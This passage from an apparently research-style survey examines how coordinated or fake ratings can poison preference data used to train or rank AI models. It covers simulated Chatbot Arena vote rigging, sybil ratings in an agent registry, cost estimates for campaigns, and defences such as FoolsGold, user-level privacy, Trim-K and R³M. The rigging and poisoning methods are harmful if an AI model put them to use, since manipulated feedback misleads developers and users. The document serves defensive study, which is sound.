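Spam filters provide the closest documented precedent for a feedback campaign. Webmail services let users mark messages as spam or "not spam" and learn from those votes. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta et al., 2011) studies fraudulent "not spam" votes that bots cast from compromised email accounts. Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, describes spam groups that marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew the data on which Google trained its classifier. These groups gave false labels to a deployed system that learned from them, although the system sorted email rather than writing answers.

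Researchers have also estimated how many votes it would take to manipulate Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. An attacker therefore controls the prompt and the vote, as a rater does, but has to work out which models wrote the answers.

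Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that with well-chosen prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts could tell a target model's answers from other models' with over 95% accuracy. Starting from the site's past votes, they then simulated an attacker who votes for the target whenever it appears. An interaction in the table is any prompt the attacker submits, including those where the target doesn't appear and the attacker doesn't vote.

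| Simulated rise | Genuine votes involving the model | Attacker's votes | Attacker's interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of votes needed to change a model's rank depends heavily on the gaps between neighbouring models. Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took from 163 to 3,125 votes.

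*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack that uses every comparison, including those without the target model. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so votes against a model that a rival has often beaten make those wins count for less. Rigging 20,000 comparisons this way raised target models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred rigged votes can improve a model's rank. A reward model has a similar weakness because all its scores come from the same parameters, so a false label on one answer can change the scores of others.

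Both attacks were simulated. As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. The simulations left out the site's existing bot protection and limits on how fast a user could vote.

Manipulation is much better documented in a marketplace for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and can pay one another. ERC-8004 is a public registry, stored on blockchains, where anyone can list an agent and anyone except its owner or authorised operator can rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all ratings on three blockchains from the registry's launch in January 2026 until mid-May, over 150,000 of them. They traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it and flagged groups of reviewers whose wallets had the same funder.

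| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Shared funding is only indirect evidence of coordination, since unrelated people can receive their first money from the same source. But the largest groups also rated one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Almost no ratings came with proof that the reviewer had used the agent.

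The costs are so low because the registry's summary function takes a plain mean, and most agents have few ratings. It also accepts almost any number as a score. To move an agent with $n$ ratings and mean $m$ to a target $\tau$, one reviewer can submit

$$(n+1)\tau - nm.$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to zero. Limiting scores to 100 would prevent this, but five top ratings would still be enough to lift most agents above 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed mean, with a limit on each reviewer's contribution. But on Base, the average rated agent has 4.3 ratings, so five fake accounts could usually control a median.

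These ratings help clients choose an agent and do not train one. There appears to be no confirmed public case of organised ratings changing a deployed chat assistant. Ordinary ratings contributed to a change in GPT‑4o, in an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI explained that the added signal from ratings, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). An organised campaign could therefore have an effect if it supplied enough of the ratings. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened, because only developers can see who rated what, and few outsiders would notice a change in the answers to one niche question.

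### Raising the price of an account

Verification and similar defences try to make a majority too expensive to buy. Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack on Chatbot Arena as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}},$$

where $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, $m$ is the number each account may take, and the last term is the cost of building the classifier that recognises the target model. Without defences, one account is enough and the classifier accounts for most of the cost, about $440. If each account could take only 100 actions, the 206,000 interactions in the table would require 2,060 accounts.

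A feedback campaign needs no classifier because its members know which model they are rating. It may also need very few accounts. Suppose a per-user cap allows each account one rating on a subject, and an account costs $1. The 300 accounts in the niche example then cost $300. To raise the total to $100,000, the developer would have to make each account cost more than $330. Higher prices protect best against campaigns that need many accounts, such as those aimed at popular subjects.

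The most direct way to make coordinated accounts more expensive is to verify users by phone number, social media profile or identity document. Most honest users already have one of these, so verification costs them no money. But Huang and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when they are no longer anonymous. The loss of privacy is greater for a chat assistant, because a rating can bring a whole conversation about someone's health or marriage into the training pool. People who share a phone or have no documents may be unable to verify. The developer could let everyone use the assistant and count only verified users' ratings, but the model would then learn from the preferences of people willing and able to verify.

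Counting feedback only from accounts above a certain age is less intrusive. It slows a campaign but makes it hardly more expensive, because one person can let a thousand accounts age at the same time. Accounts stolen from real users, like those in the "not spam" attacks, are already old. The rule also excludes feedback from honest new users.

A reputation system gives more weight to accounts with a good record. Huang and colleagues propose a related test that calculates how probable a user's votes would be if they came from a typical honest voter, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of simulated honest voters look as unusual. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking then. Min and colleagues found that when attackers made about 20% of their votes ordinary ones, the detection rate for one attack fell to 20%,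 while the target model lost less than 15% of its gain in rank. Such a test can also penalise honest people with unusual tastes.

A shared funding source can also be evidence that one party controls several accounts. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each funding source instead of each wallet. The developer of an assistant could treat all accounts that share a payment card as one participant. This would also combine family members or employees of a company who share a card, and it would not work for free accounts, which need no card.

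### Looking for accounts that push the same way

Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, needs neither an identity check nor an honest majority. It assumes that fake accounts with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do. For each client $i$, the server adds up all updates so far into a vector $H_i$, finds the other client whose vector points in the most similar direction, and sets the weight

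$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} \cos(H_i, H_j).$$

It then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and pushes high weights towards 1 and low ones towards 0. Suppose two fake clients have a similarity of 0.95, while no honest client has a similarity above 0.2 with any other client. Before rescaling, the fakes have weights of 0.05 and the honest clients have weights of at least 0.8. After both adjustments, the fakes have a weight of zero. A further correction reduces the penalty for honest clients that happen to resemble a fake one.

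FoolsGold looks for clients that resemble one another, so more fake accounts make an attack easier to detect. In one test on digits, it stopped 990 fake clients against only ten honest ones, where no median could help. This is consistent with the one-half limit because FoolsGold assumes that honest clients differ from one another, while the proof of the limit includes the case where they agree perfectly. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble, and in one such test it penalised an honest client by mistake.

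An attacker who crafts updates can disguise them by having one fake client add a random vector to its update and another subtract the same vector. The two updates then look different, but their total effect is unchanged. Raters cannot add vectors, although two accounts could imitate this by rating unrelated answers in opposite ways. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold against five fake clients with different mixes of training data, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time for every mix they tried. Those tests used image classifiers, and nobody appears to have tried FoolsGold on per-user updates from a chat assistant's ratings.

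FoolsGold's assumption would fail in the niche example. If all 340 accounts rate only that question, the 40 honest users push in the same direction as one another, just as the 300 campaign accounts do, and FoolsGold cannot distinguish the coordinated group from the honest one. The honest users would avoid being down-weighted only if they also rated other questions and those ratings varied enough to set them apart.

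The method also needs a lot of data and computation. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server needs memory for all their vectors. A million users form about 500 billion pairs. Comparing only the 340 raters of one question takes about 58,000 comparisons, but the developer must then decide which ratings concern the same question. In federated learning, Fung and colleagues also have to rule out secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates. A chat assistant's developer already sees every rating, but would have to keep a long-term record for each account, which conflicts with removing user IDs to protect privacy.

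Identity checks cannot stop a campaign of 300 real people, because each volunteer or paid rater can have one verified account with years of ordinary use. Huang and colleagues concede that it is almost impossible to prevent an attacker from hiring such people. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend training only on data from known sources, but add that authentic users also have reasons to rate strategically, to promote views or products they favour.

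## Telling manipulation from honest disagreement

If 300 verified people all rate an answer the same way, the developer has to decide whether they are manipulating the model or simply agree with one another. Robust aggregation cannot settle this, because it limits the influence of anyone whose input is far from the rest, including people with unusual opinions.

The problem is smaller when honest participants have similar data. If ten hospitals label the same kind of X-ray, each image has a correct label, and the hospitals' updates differ mainly because each has a limited sample. With more images, the honest updates become more alike, which makes a malicious one easier to detect. Collecting more ratings from each user, by contrast, measures their opinions more precisely, but those opinions may still be opposed. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of hate-speech moderation, where honest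 users will disagree about which words are abusive.

### Ten users, two of them malicious

Suppose ten users, two of them attackers, each report a preferred value for a parameter. Five of the eight honest users report +1 and three report −1, so the honest average is (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25. Both attackers report −1, so the developer sees five reports of +1 and five of −1, with a mean of 0. The median is also 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end, because it keeps three of each. Krum gives all ten reports the same score, so its result depends on how it breaks the tie.

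Under a trimmed mean, the attackers would gain nothing by reporting −5 instead, because the result would still be 0. They can therefore vote exactly as the real minority does, which leaves nothing unusual to detect.

No rule based only on these ten numbers can reliably do better than returning 0. The honest average is 0.25 if both attackers are among the users who reported −1, and −0.25 if both are among those who reported +1. Returning 0 limits the error to 0.25 in either case, so it is the safest answer, even though it hides the honest majority's preference.

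Other splits allow larger errors. The general limit mentioned earlier, $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users, comes from the same ambiguity. Suppose that $F$ of $N$ users want one value, the other $N-F$ want another, and the two values are a distance $D$ apart. If the smaller group consists of the attackers, all honest users agree, and a robust algorithm must return their value. But the $F$ attackers could instead belong to the larger group. In that case, $F$ of the $N-F$ honest users want the other value, and the algorithm's answer misses the honest average by

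$$\frac{F}{N-F}\, D.$$

For two attackers among ten users and $D = 2$, this is 0.5. Reducing it requires fewer attackers, less disagreement among honest users, or information besides the ratings.

### Treating outliers as attackers

A developer could exclude users whose feedback is far from the norm. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that this can mean ignoring minority views, which they consider unethical. They also point out that attackers can always claim their data are honest, which is hard to disprove in areas without a clear right answer, such as content moderation.

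Jiang and colleagues also describe the problem as unsolved. For example, a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation could produce indistinguishable updates. They suggest two partial remedies. One is to choose a few trusted clients as anchors and filter out updates that differ too much from theirs in direction or length. The other is semantic invariance filtering, which compares a client's preferences on safe prompts with known safe behaviour.

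Trusted anchors work like the server's own data in FLTrust, and they can make the result worse when honest users disagree. If the trusted data point to +1 in the ten-user example, FLTrust gives no weight to the five users who reported −1, although three of them are honest and only two are attackers. Its result of +1 differs from the honest average by 0.75, three times the error of the plain mean.

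The test on safe prompts would catch attackers who rate everything perversely. But someone who wants to plant a single claim can pass it by answering the test prompts as most people would. A sincere member of the distrustful community might also fail it if the prompts include medical ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that neither remedy solves the underlying problem, although both make attacks harder.

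For future work, they propose assuming that all honest clients' preferences lie within a fixed distance of a shared starting point, and treating anyone outside that range as an attacker. They would measure this with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For a choice between two answers, this is the difference between two percentages. If the starting point is a 60% preference for the first answer and the permitted distance is 30 percentage points, the rule would reject a community that prefers that answer 10% of the time but accept an attacker who picks it 31% of the time. The rule limits how far an attacker can deviate from the starting point, but only by treating the most unusual honest users as attackers.

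### What a filter removes when nobody is attacking

Filtering can change what a model learns even if every rater is honest. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a filter based on consistency. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that produced InstructGPT.) They argue that many ratings do not express a settled opinion. One annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

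In one dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much the scores varied within a subject, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. If the two were about equal, the researchers took this as a sign that the annotator had no firm opinion on the subject.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, chosen because real projects often have only a few, removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A developer who applied this filter would therefore remove mostly people with a more permissive view of harm, without excluding any recognisable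 group.

Some of the flips may come from using only part of the group. Keeping the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but keeping the less consistent half also changed it on 11. The measure can also penalise careful annotators, because someone who scores mild prompts on a subject low and severe ones high will show a lot of variation. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

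A consistency filter would also be a poor defence against a campaign. People who follow a script rate very consistently, so the filter would keep their ratings and discard those of some honest users who disagree with them.

### Coordination as a tool for users

Security researchers usually treat coordinated changes to training data as an attack. Researchers on algorithmic collective action study the same behaviour as a way for users to gain some control over systems that affect them. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) began this line of work by modelling a group, called a collective, that pools its members' data and tells them how to change it before a company trains on it. They concluded that even a very small fraction of users can have significant control over the result.

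In the simplest version, the collective wants a classifier to give a chosen label to any input that contains a signal, such as an unusual character in a résumé. Members add the signal to their own data and attach the chosen label. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for a collective that supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the data:

$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\; P_0(X^*)\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\Delta + \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

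The success rate $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the trained classifier gives the chosen label to an ordinary input after someone adds the signal. $P_0(X^*)$ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. The gap $\Delta$ measures how much more likely another label is than the chosen one in that data, and $\varepsilon$ allows for a classifier that does not fit its training data perfectly.

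With a perfect classifier ($\varepsilon = 0$) and the least favourable gap ($\Delta = 1$), a collective with 1% of the data succeeds at least $1 - 99 \times 0.001 \approx 90\%$ of the time if the signal appears in 0.1% of other people's data. If the signal appears in 1% of other people's data, the guarantee drops to 1%. The formula gives only a minimum, so the collective may do better. The formula applies to classifiers, but it fits the evidence from language models that a few examples can be enough to teach a claim nobody else discusses.

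Karan and colleagues tested how much such a collective depends on its members following instructions. A language model learned to predict suitable jobs from résumés, and members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words. With perfect coordination, the collective succeeded almost 100% of the time. When many members used the wrong character or put it in the wrong places, success could fall below 60%. A small campaign may be more effective than a larger one if its members make fewer mistakes. A collective with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate.

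Several collectives may also act at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) found that a collective's success rate could drop from nearly 100% when acting alone to nearly 25% when another was active. In one test, two collectives used different text characters and aimed for different jobs, but still interfered with each other because the model's software for splitting text into pieces treated the two characters as identical.

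The same researchers ran a test with film ratings, which are closer to feedback on a chat assistant. Groups of 10 to 50 users changed their ratings of selected films to five stars or one star to influence a recommendation system. A group that promoted some films and a group that demoted others worked against each other, even when the researchers built the groups around users with very different tastes.

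Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out when such groups help or hinder one another. Suppose $M$ collectives of equal size together supply a fraction $\bar\alpha$ of the data, and a fraction $p$ of each one's data contains a given signal. Each is guaranteed to succeed on that signal, apart from a small allowance for sampling error in the overall success rate, if

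$$p > (M-1)\,\Delta + \frac{M}{\bar\alpha}\,\kappa.$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how strongly another collective's data favour a competing label for the same signal, and is negative if they favour the same label. The constant $\kappa$ accounts for resistance from ordinary users' data, an imperfect classifier and sampling error.

Suppose four collectives each have 1% of the data, all of it containing their signal, and $\kappa$ is 0.02. If they promote the same label for the same signal, they count as one collective with 4%, which is above the 2% they need. If they use unrelated signals, each has only 1%, which is too little. If they promote different labels for the same signal, none would have a guarantee even if they were larger.

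The condition depends only on the data the groups submit, not on whether they planned together or happened to agree. The effect on the model is the same either way, so a developer who objects to coordination itself would need evidence of how people came to submit the data.

Researchers describe this behaviour in very different terms. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) imagine neighbourhood associations that influence a city's text classifier. Residents of a waterfront area document chronic flooding and coordinate their forum posts so that the classifier recommends rain gardens. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) describe users who form a cartel, and note the close relation to data poisoning. Members can pool their data to estimate their chances of success before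 they act. Larger groups make better estimates, so Gauthier and colleagues suggest that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

Karan, Karahalios and colleagues object to calling such users attackers and the company a defender, because these terms imply that the system is good for everyone and worth defending. They do not claim that all collective action is beneficial, and they accept that people could use their findings for worse purposes.

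### Honest users who pull models apart

Uncoordinated feedback can also have the effect of a campaign. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 people in the United States tried four AI systems and then chose one. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each developer trains on its own users' feedback, the models could become more politically different, which might then separate their users further.

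Törnberg and colleagues tested the effect of such feedback by using DPO to train two copies of each of three models on simulated preferences drawn from opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the two parties differ strongly. The two copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave different answers to 41% of the questions, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

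The 90–10 split was a stress test, and the training was strong. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some of the differences may come from randomness in training, since the researchers did not compare two copies trained on the same audience. The simulated users were also simpler than real ones, because everyone in a party ranked the answers the same way.

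Mixing the audiences' feedback removed most of the effect. In a single series of runs with a smaller Qwen model, the two copies answered 31.9% of questions differently when they learned from separate feedback, but only 3.8% when both learned from the whole population's preferences. Törnberg and colleagues point out that training is still political, because someone has to decide whose preferences make up the common pool.

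Robust aggregation within each audience could make the separation worse. Suppose 90 of one model's 100 users want a parameter to be +1 and 10 want −1, while the other model's users are split the opposite way. Averaging puts the two models at +0.8 and −0.8, but taking the median puts them at +1 and −1. The median removes the minority's influence in each audience, even though nobody has manipulated anything.

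### Possible criteria for manipulation

A developer who wants to act against manipulation but not against disagreement needs some other way to define it. People might object to a campaign because its members use several accounts each, because they deceive others, because their ratings are insincere, or because the result harms other people. These invented cases show that the objections do not always apply together:

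| Case | Several accounts each | False claims | Insincere ratings | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan uses 50 accounts to praise a favourite singer | Yes | No | No | Little |
| Volunteers promote a headline they know is false | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients approve medical advice they wrongly believe | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drivers mark good answers as bad during a pay dispute | No | No | Yes | Some |
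| Residents ask for rain gardens on streets that flood | No | No | No | Little |

Extra accounts are the easiest to object to, because the developer does not have to judge the opinion behind them. Suppose the two attackers in the ten-user example were extra accounts belonging to one of the three honest users who wanted −1. Removing them would restore the honest average of 0.25, and the developer would do the same to extra accounts held by a supporter of +1. But this policy would not affect the volunteers with the false headline, because they have only one account each.

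Sincerity matters more in principle, but the developer cannot observe it. If the two attackers in the example really wanted −1, they would be ordinary users, the average opinion of all ten would be 0, and the plain mean would be exactly right. Whether the result is wrong therefore depends on what two people privately want. Ghafouri and colleagues' findings suggest that many raters may also have no settled opinion to report. A strategyproof rule, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, would give people less reason to be insincere without requiring the developer to detect who is.

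Insincerity is not always malicious either. Collective action often requires people to submit data that do not reflect their circumstances, as when members attach the collective's chosen job to their résumés. The drivers in the table do something similar. Whether people see this as sabotage or legitimate protest probably depends on what they think of the pay dispute.

Deception can mean spreading falsehoods or concealing the campaign itself. A developer can check factual claims, such as a headline about a company, and refuse to train on false ones. The same check applies to the patients and doesn't require accusing them of bad faith. Fact-checking does not help with questions that have no agreed factual answer, such as which words are abusive.

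Concealment is a weaker sign of manipulation. The Reddit community that spread the story about Trump's death organised in public, while workers may have good reason to hide a campaign from a company that could punish them. Gauthier and colleagues mention that people who alter their data may face risks.

Every rating that changes a shared model, even one that nobody would call manipulative, affects people who had no part in it. For example, job applicants who influence a résumé classifier may take interviews from others. The developer therefore has to decide which harms are serious enough to act on. If it relies on annotators to decide, the answer can depend on which annotators it keeps.

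Serious harm is a good reason to reject a change, whoever wants it. A developer should not teach a model to write code that skips security checks, even if most users sincerely prefer such code. But this is a judgement about the model's behaviour, and it does not show that the people who gave the ratings were manipulating the model.

These criteria would justify removing extra accounts, false factual claims and dangerous behaviour. They would not settle what to do when 300 real people organise to promote a sincere opinion on a disputed question that only 40 other users have rated. Parties may organise their supporters in an election, but their opponents know about the vote and can do the same. Most users of an assistant do not know that a few hundred ratings might decide how it answers a question. All 340 ratings could be honest and still not represent the users who will read the answers.

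## Robust aggregation of preferences instead of gradients

A developer can apply the idea of robust aggregation directly to the feedback, and so limit a campaign's influence without computing per-user updates. Existing methods apply it to votes, preference pairs or estimates of what each user wants.

### One vote per user

The simplest method counts each user once. Suppose 900 honest users rate an answer and 630 approve of it. Ten campaign accounts then add 100 disapprovals each. If the developer pools all ratings, approval falls from 70% to 630 out of 1,900, or 33%. With one vote per account, approval is 630 out of 910, or 69%.

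The cap limits how many ratings each account can contribute but not how many accounts a campaign can recruit, so its protection depends on what an account costs. With 600 campaign accounts, approval falls to 42% despite the cap. The campaign needs more than 360 accounts to create a majority of disapprovals, because honest approvals outnumber honest disapprovals by 360. If honest users are evenly split, a handful of accounts is enough.

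Users of a chat assistant mostly rate different answers, so the developer has to decide what the one vote covers. A limit on each user's total, like the 200 prompts per customer for InstructGPT, is easy to apply but lets a user direct all their ratings at one claim. The developer could instead weight ratings so that each user's add up to 1, but this favours accounts that rate only one answer. If each of the 900 honest users has rated 50 answers, their ratings of this one count 0.02 each, or 18 in total, while ten accounts that rate only this answer count 10. Approval drops to 45%. Counting one vote per user on each subject avoids this problem but requires sorting ratings by subject.

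### Differential privacy as a cap

User-level differential privacy is a formal version of the cap that covers everything a user submits. A training procedure $M$, which includes some random noise, has this property if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

for any set $O$ of possible trained models and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one user's data. The original purpose was to stop a trained model from revealing much about any individual. But the same condition limits what any individual can do to the model.

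Let $O$ be the set of models that repeat a false claim, and suppose that training on honest data alone produces such a model 1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, replacing one user's honest data with an attacker's can raise this to at most 1.1%. The factors multiply, so ten attackers can raise it to at most 2.7%, and with 50 the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability. The guarantee doesn't require an honest majority, but it weakens as the number of attackers grows. It also limits honest users' influence in the same way, so ten people who correct a mistake may have little effect.

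Most private training methods protect single ratings, which is much weaker than protecting all of a user's ratings together. If one rating has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a user with 100 ratings has $\varepsilon = 10$, and the factor by which the protected data can change the probability of any training outcome rises from at most 1.1 to about 22,000. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary DPO on several families of language models, but leaves user-level protection to future work.

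*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomised response, a standard way of protecting labels, also fails for users with many ratings. The method flips each label with a fixed probability. To protect all $m$ labels of one user at $\varepsilon = 1$, it must keep each label unchanged with probability $\sigma(1/m)$. That is 73% for one label but only 50.2% for 100, where the labels are almost pure noise.

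Their own method averages the gradients from each user's labels, removes outlying averages and adds noise in proportion to the spread of the rest. If each user gives 100 labels instead of one, the error bound for randomised response becomes ten times larger, while the bound for the new method becomes ten times smaller. In tests with language models that wrote text with a given sentiment or summarised posts, the new method outperformed earlier methods with user-level privacy.

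Those tests measured the model's quality at a given level of privacy, not its resistance to a campaign. The method also treats prompts and answers as public and protects only the labels. This suits paid annotators who judge prepared examples, but chat users also choose the prompts, and the guarantee does not limit how those prompts affect the model.

### Removing the most influential pairs

Trim-K, the defence by Yang and colleagues, scores each preference pair without considering who rated it. The score, $s_i = \beta \lVert v_i \rVert$, is the length of the fixed gradient shift that flipping the pair's label causes in a log-linear policy. An attacker cannot change the score by flipping the label. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, whether or not anyone has flipped their labels, and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but gives them less weight, and the pair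 with the highest score gets the least.

Suppose that an attacker flips at most $K$ of $N$ labels. With Trim-K, the average gradient then differs from that of DPO on the full, clean dataset by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}\Big) + \frac{K}{N-K}\, s_{(K+1)},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. The first term covers the loss of clean pairs, and the second covers flips among the pairs that remain.

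If there are 10,000 pairs, $K = 100$, the 100 removed pairs have scores of 0.2, and the next highest score is 0.05, the surviving flips can shift the gradient by at most 0.0005, compared with 0.002 without trimming. But losing clean pairs can add up to 0.0025, for a total of 0.003. This formula can never be used to show that trimming is better than doing nothing, because one of its terms, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}$, is the limit for plain DPO. Trimming helps only if the remaining pairs provide much the same information as the removed ones, so that losing clean pairs shifts the gradient by much less than its limit.

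That loss can be substantial, because a pair's honest contribution to the gradient is also proportional to $v_i$. The removed pairs are those whose answers differ most, and the model may learn a lot from them. When Yang and colleagues removed 30% of a clean dataset of 160,000 pairs, the trained policy diverged by 0.018 from one trained on all the data. Soft-Trim-K reduced this divergence to 0.007.

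With 30% of the labels flipped, Trim-K's effect depended on which labels the attacker chose. If the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, Trim-K removed every flip and reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. But if the attacker chose flips that together pushed the model towards a target policy, Trim-K increased the divergence from 0.289 to 0.335, because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Against this second attack, a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters reduced the divergence to 0.130 on its own and to 0.118 when combined with Trim-K.

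Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets: Reddit posts (SHP), conversations with an assistant (HH-RLHF) and answers compared by an AI system (UltraFeedback). The table gives the divergence from clean training, measured on two answers per prompt instead of 100, so these numbers can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Trim-K | Penalty only | Trim-K and penalty |
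|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 30%, the penalty accounts for nearly all the improvement. At 5%, which is closer to what a campaign might manage, both defences that include the penalty move the policy further from clean training than the attack does. The guarantee fails if $K$ is below the true number of flips, which the developer doesn't know.

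Yang and colleagues have not tested Trim-K on a language model. Their closest test uses a network with eight hidden units that takes fixed text features as input, and their proofs do not cover it. In that test too, Trim-K alone did worse than plain DPO under a 30% attack, while Trim-K with the penalty did best. Trimming might also miss a campaign for one narrow claim, because two long answers that differ only in that claim may have similar features, which gives the pair a low score.

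### Treating false labels as outliers

Trim-K scores pairs before training, whereas R³M looks for suspicious labels during it. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each pair its own correction $\delta_i \ge 0$, which can explain a label that the rewards do not. If $m_i$ is the margin by which the reward model favours the answer labelled as better, the loss on the pair is

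$$-\log \sigma(m_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\, \delta_i.$$

The correction penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. For a given margin $m_i$, the best correction is $\max\{0,\ \log(1/\lambda - 1) - m_i\}$, which takes almost no extra computation.

The correction limits each label's influence, because no label's weight can exceed $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a label that contradicts the model by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.88.

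R³M helps whichever side has more labels. Suppose 300 campaign labels and 40 honest ones compare the same two answers, and no other data affect the result. Ordinary training gives an 88% preference for the campaign's answer, since 300 of the 340 labels favour it. With $\lambda = 0.6$, R³M treats the 40 honest labels as outliers, and the preference rises to 92%. If the campaign had the 40 labels and honest users had the 300, R³M would reduce the preference for the campaign's answer from 12% to 8%.

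Bukharin and colleagues prove that, with $s$ corrupted labels among $n$, the squared error in the learned rewards is at most of the order

$$\frac{s}{n} + \frac{\text{number of prompt–answer combinations}}{n}.$$

The error is therefore guaranteed to vanish only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. If 10% of the labels are always corrupt, the guarantee allows an error that persists however much data is added. The theorem also uses a penalty equivalent to $\lambda = 1$ in the formula above. At that value the limit on the weights has no effect and every correction is zero, so the bound holds equally for ordinary reward learning, and evidence that R³M improves on it has to come from experiments.

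Bukharin and colleagues ran such experiments on simulated robots and on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. For Llama-2, they added the same corrections to DPO, and another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the answers with those from before preference tuning. On a public dialogue dataset, R³M's answers won 64% of comparisons and DPO's won 60%. On summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%. Discarding doubtful pairs and retraining did about as well on summaries but took twice as much computation. R³M also beat DPO after the researchers flipped some of the labels at random.

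Tests with randomly flipped labels are a poor guide to how a method will handle a coordinated campaign. Yang and colleagues tested another method, designed to correct for random flips, on their 160,000 pairs. It reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010 when 30% of labels were flipped at random, but increased it from 0.289 to 1.079 under the targeted attack.

### Rewarding honest answers

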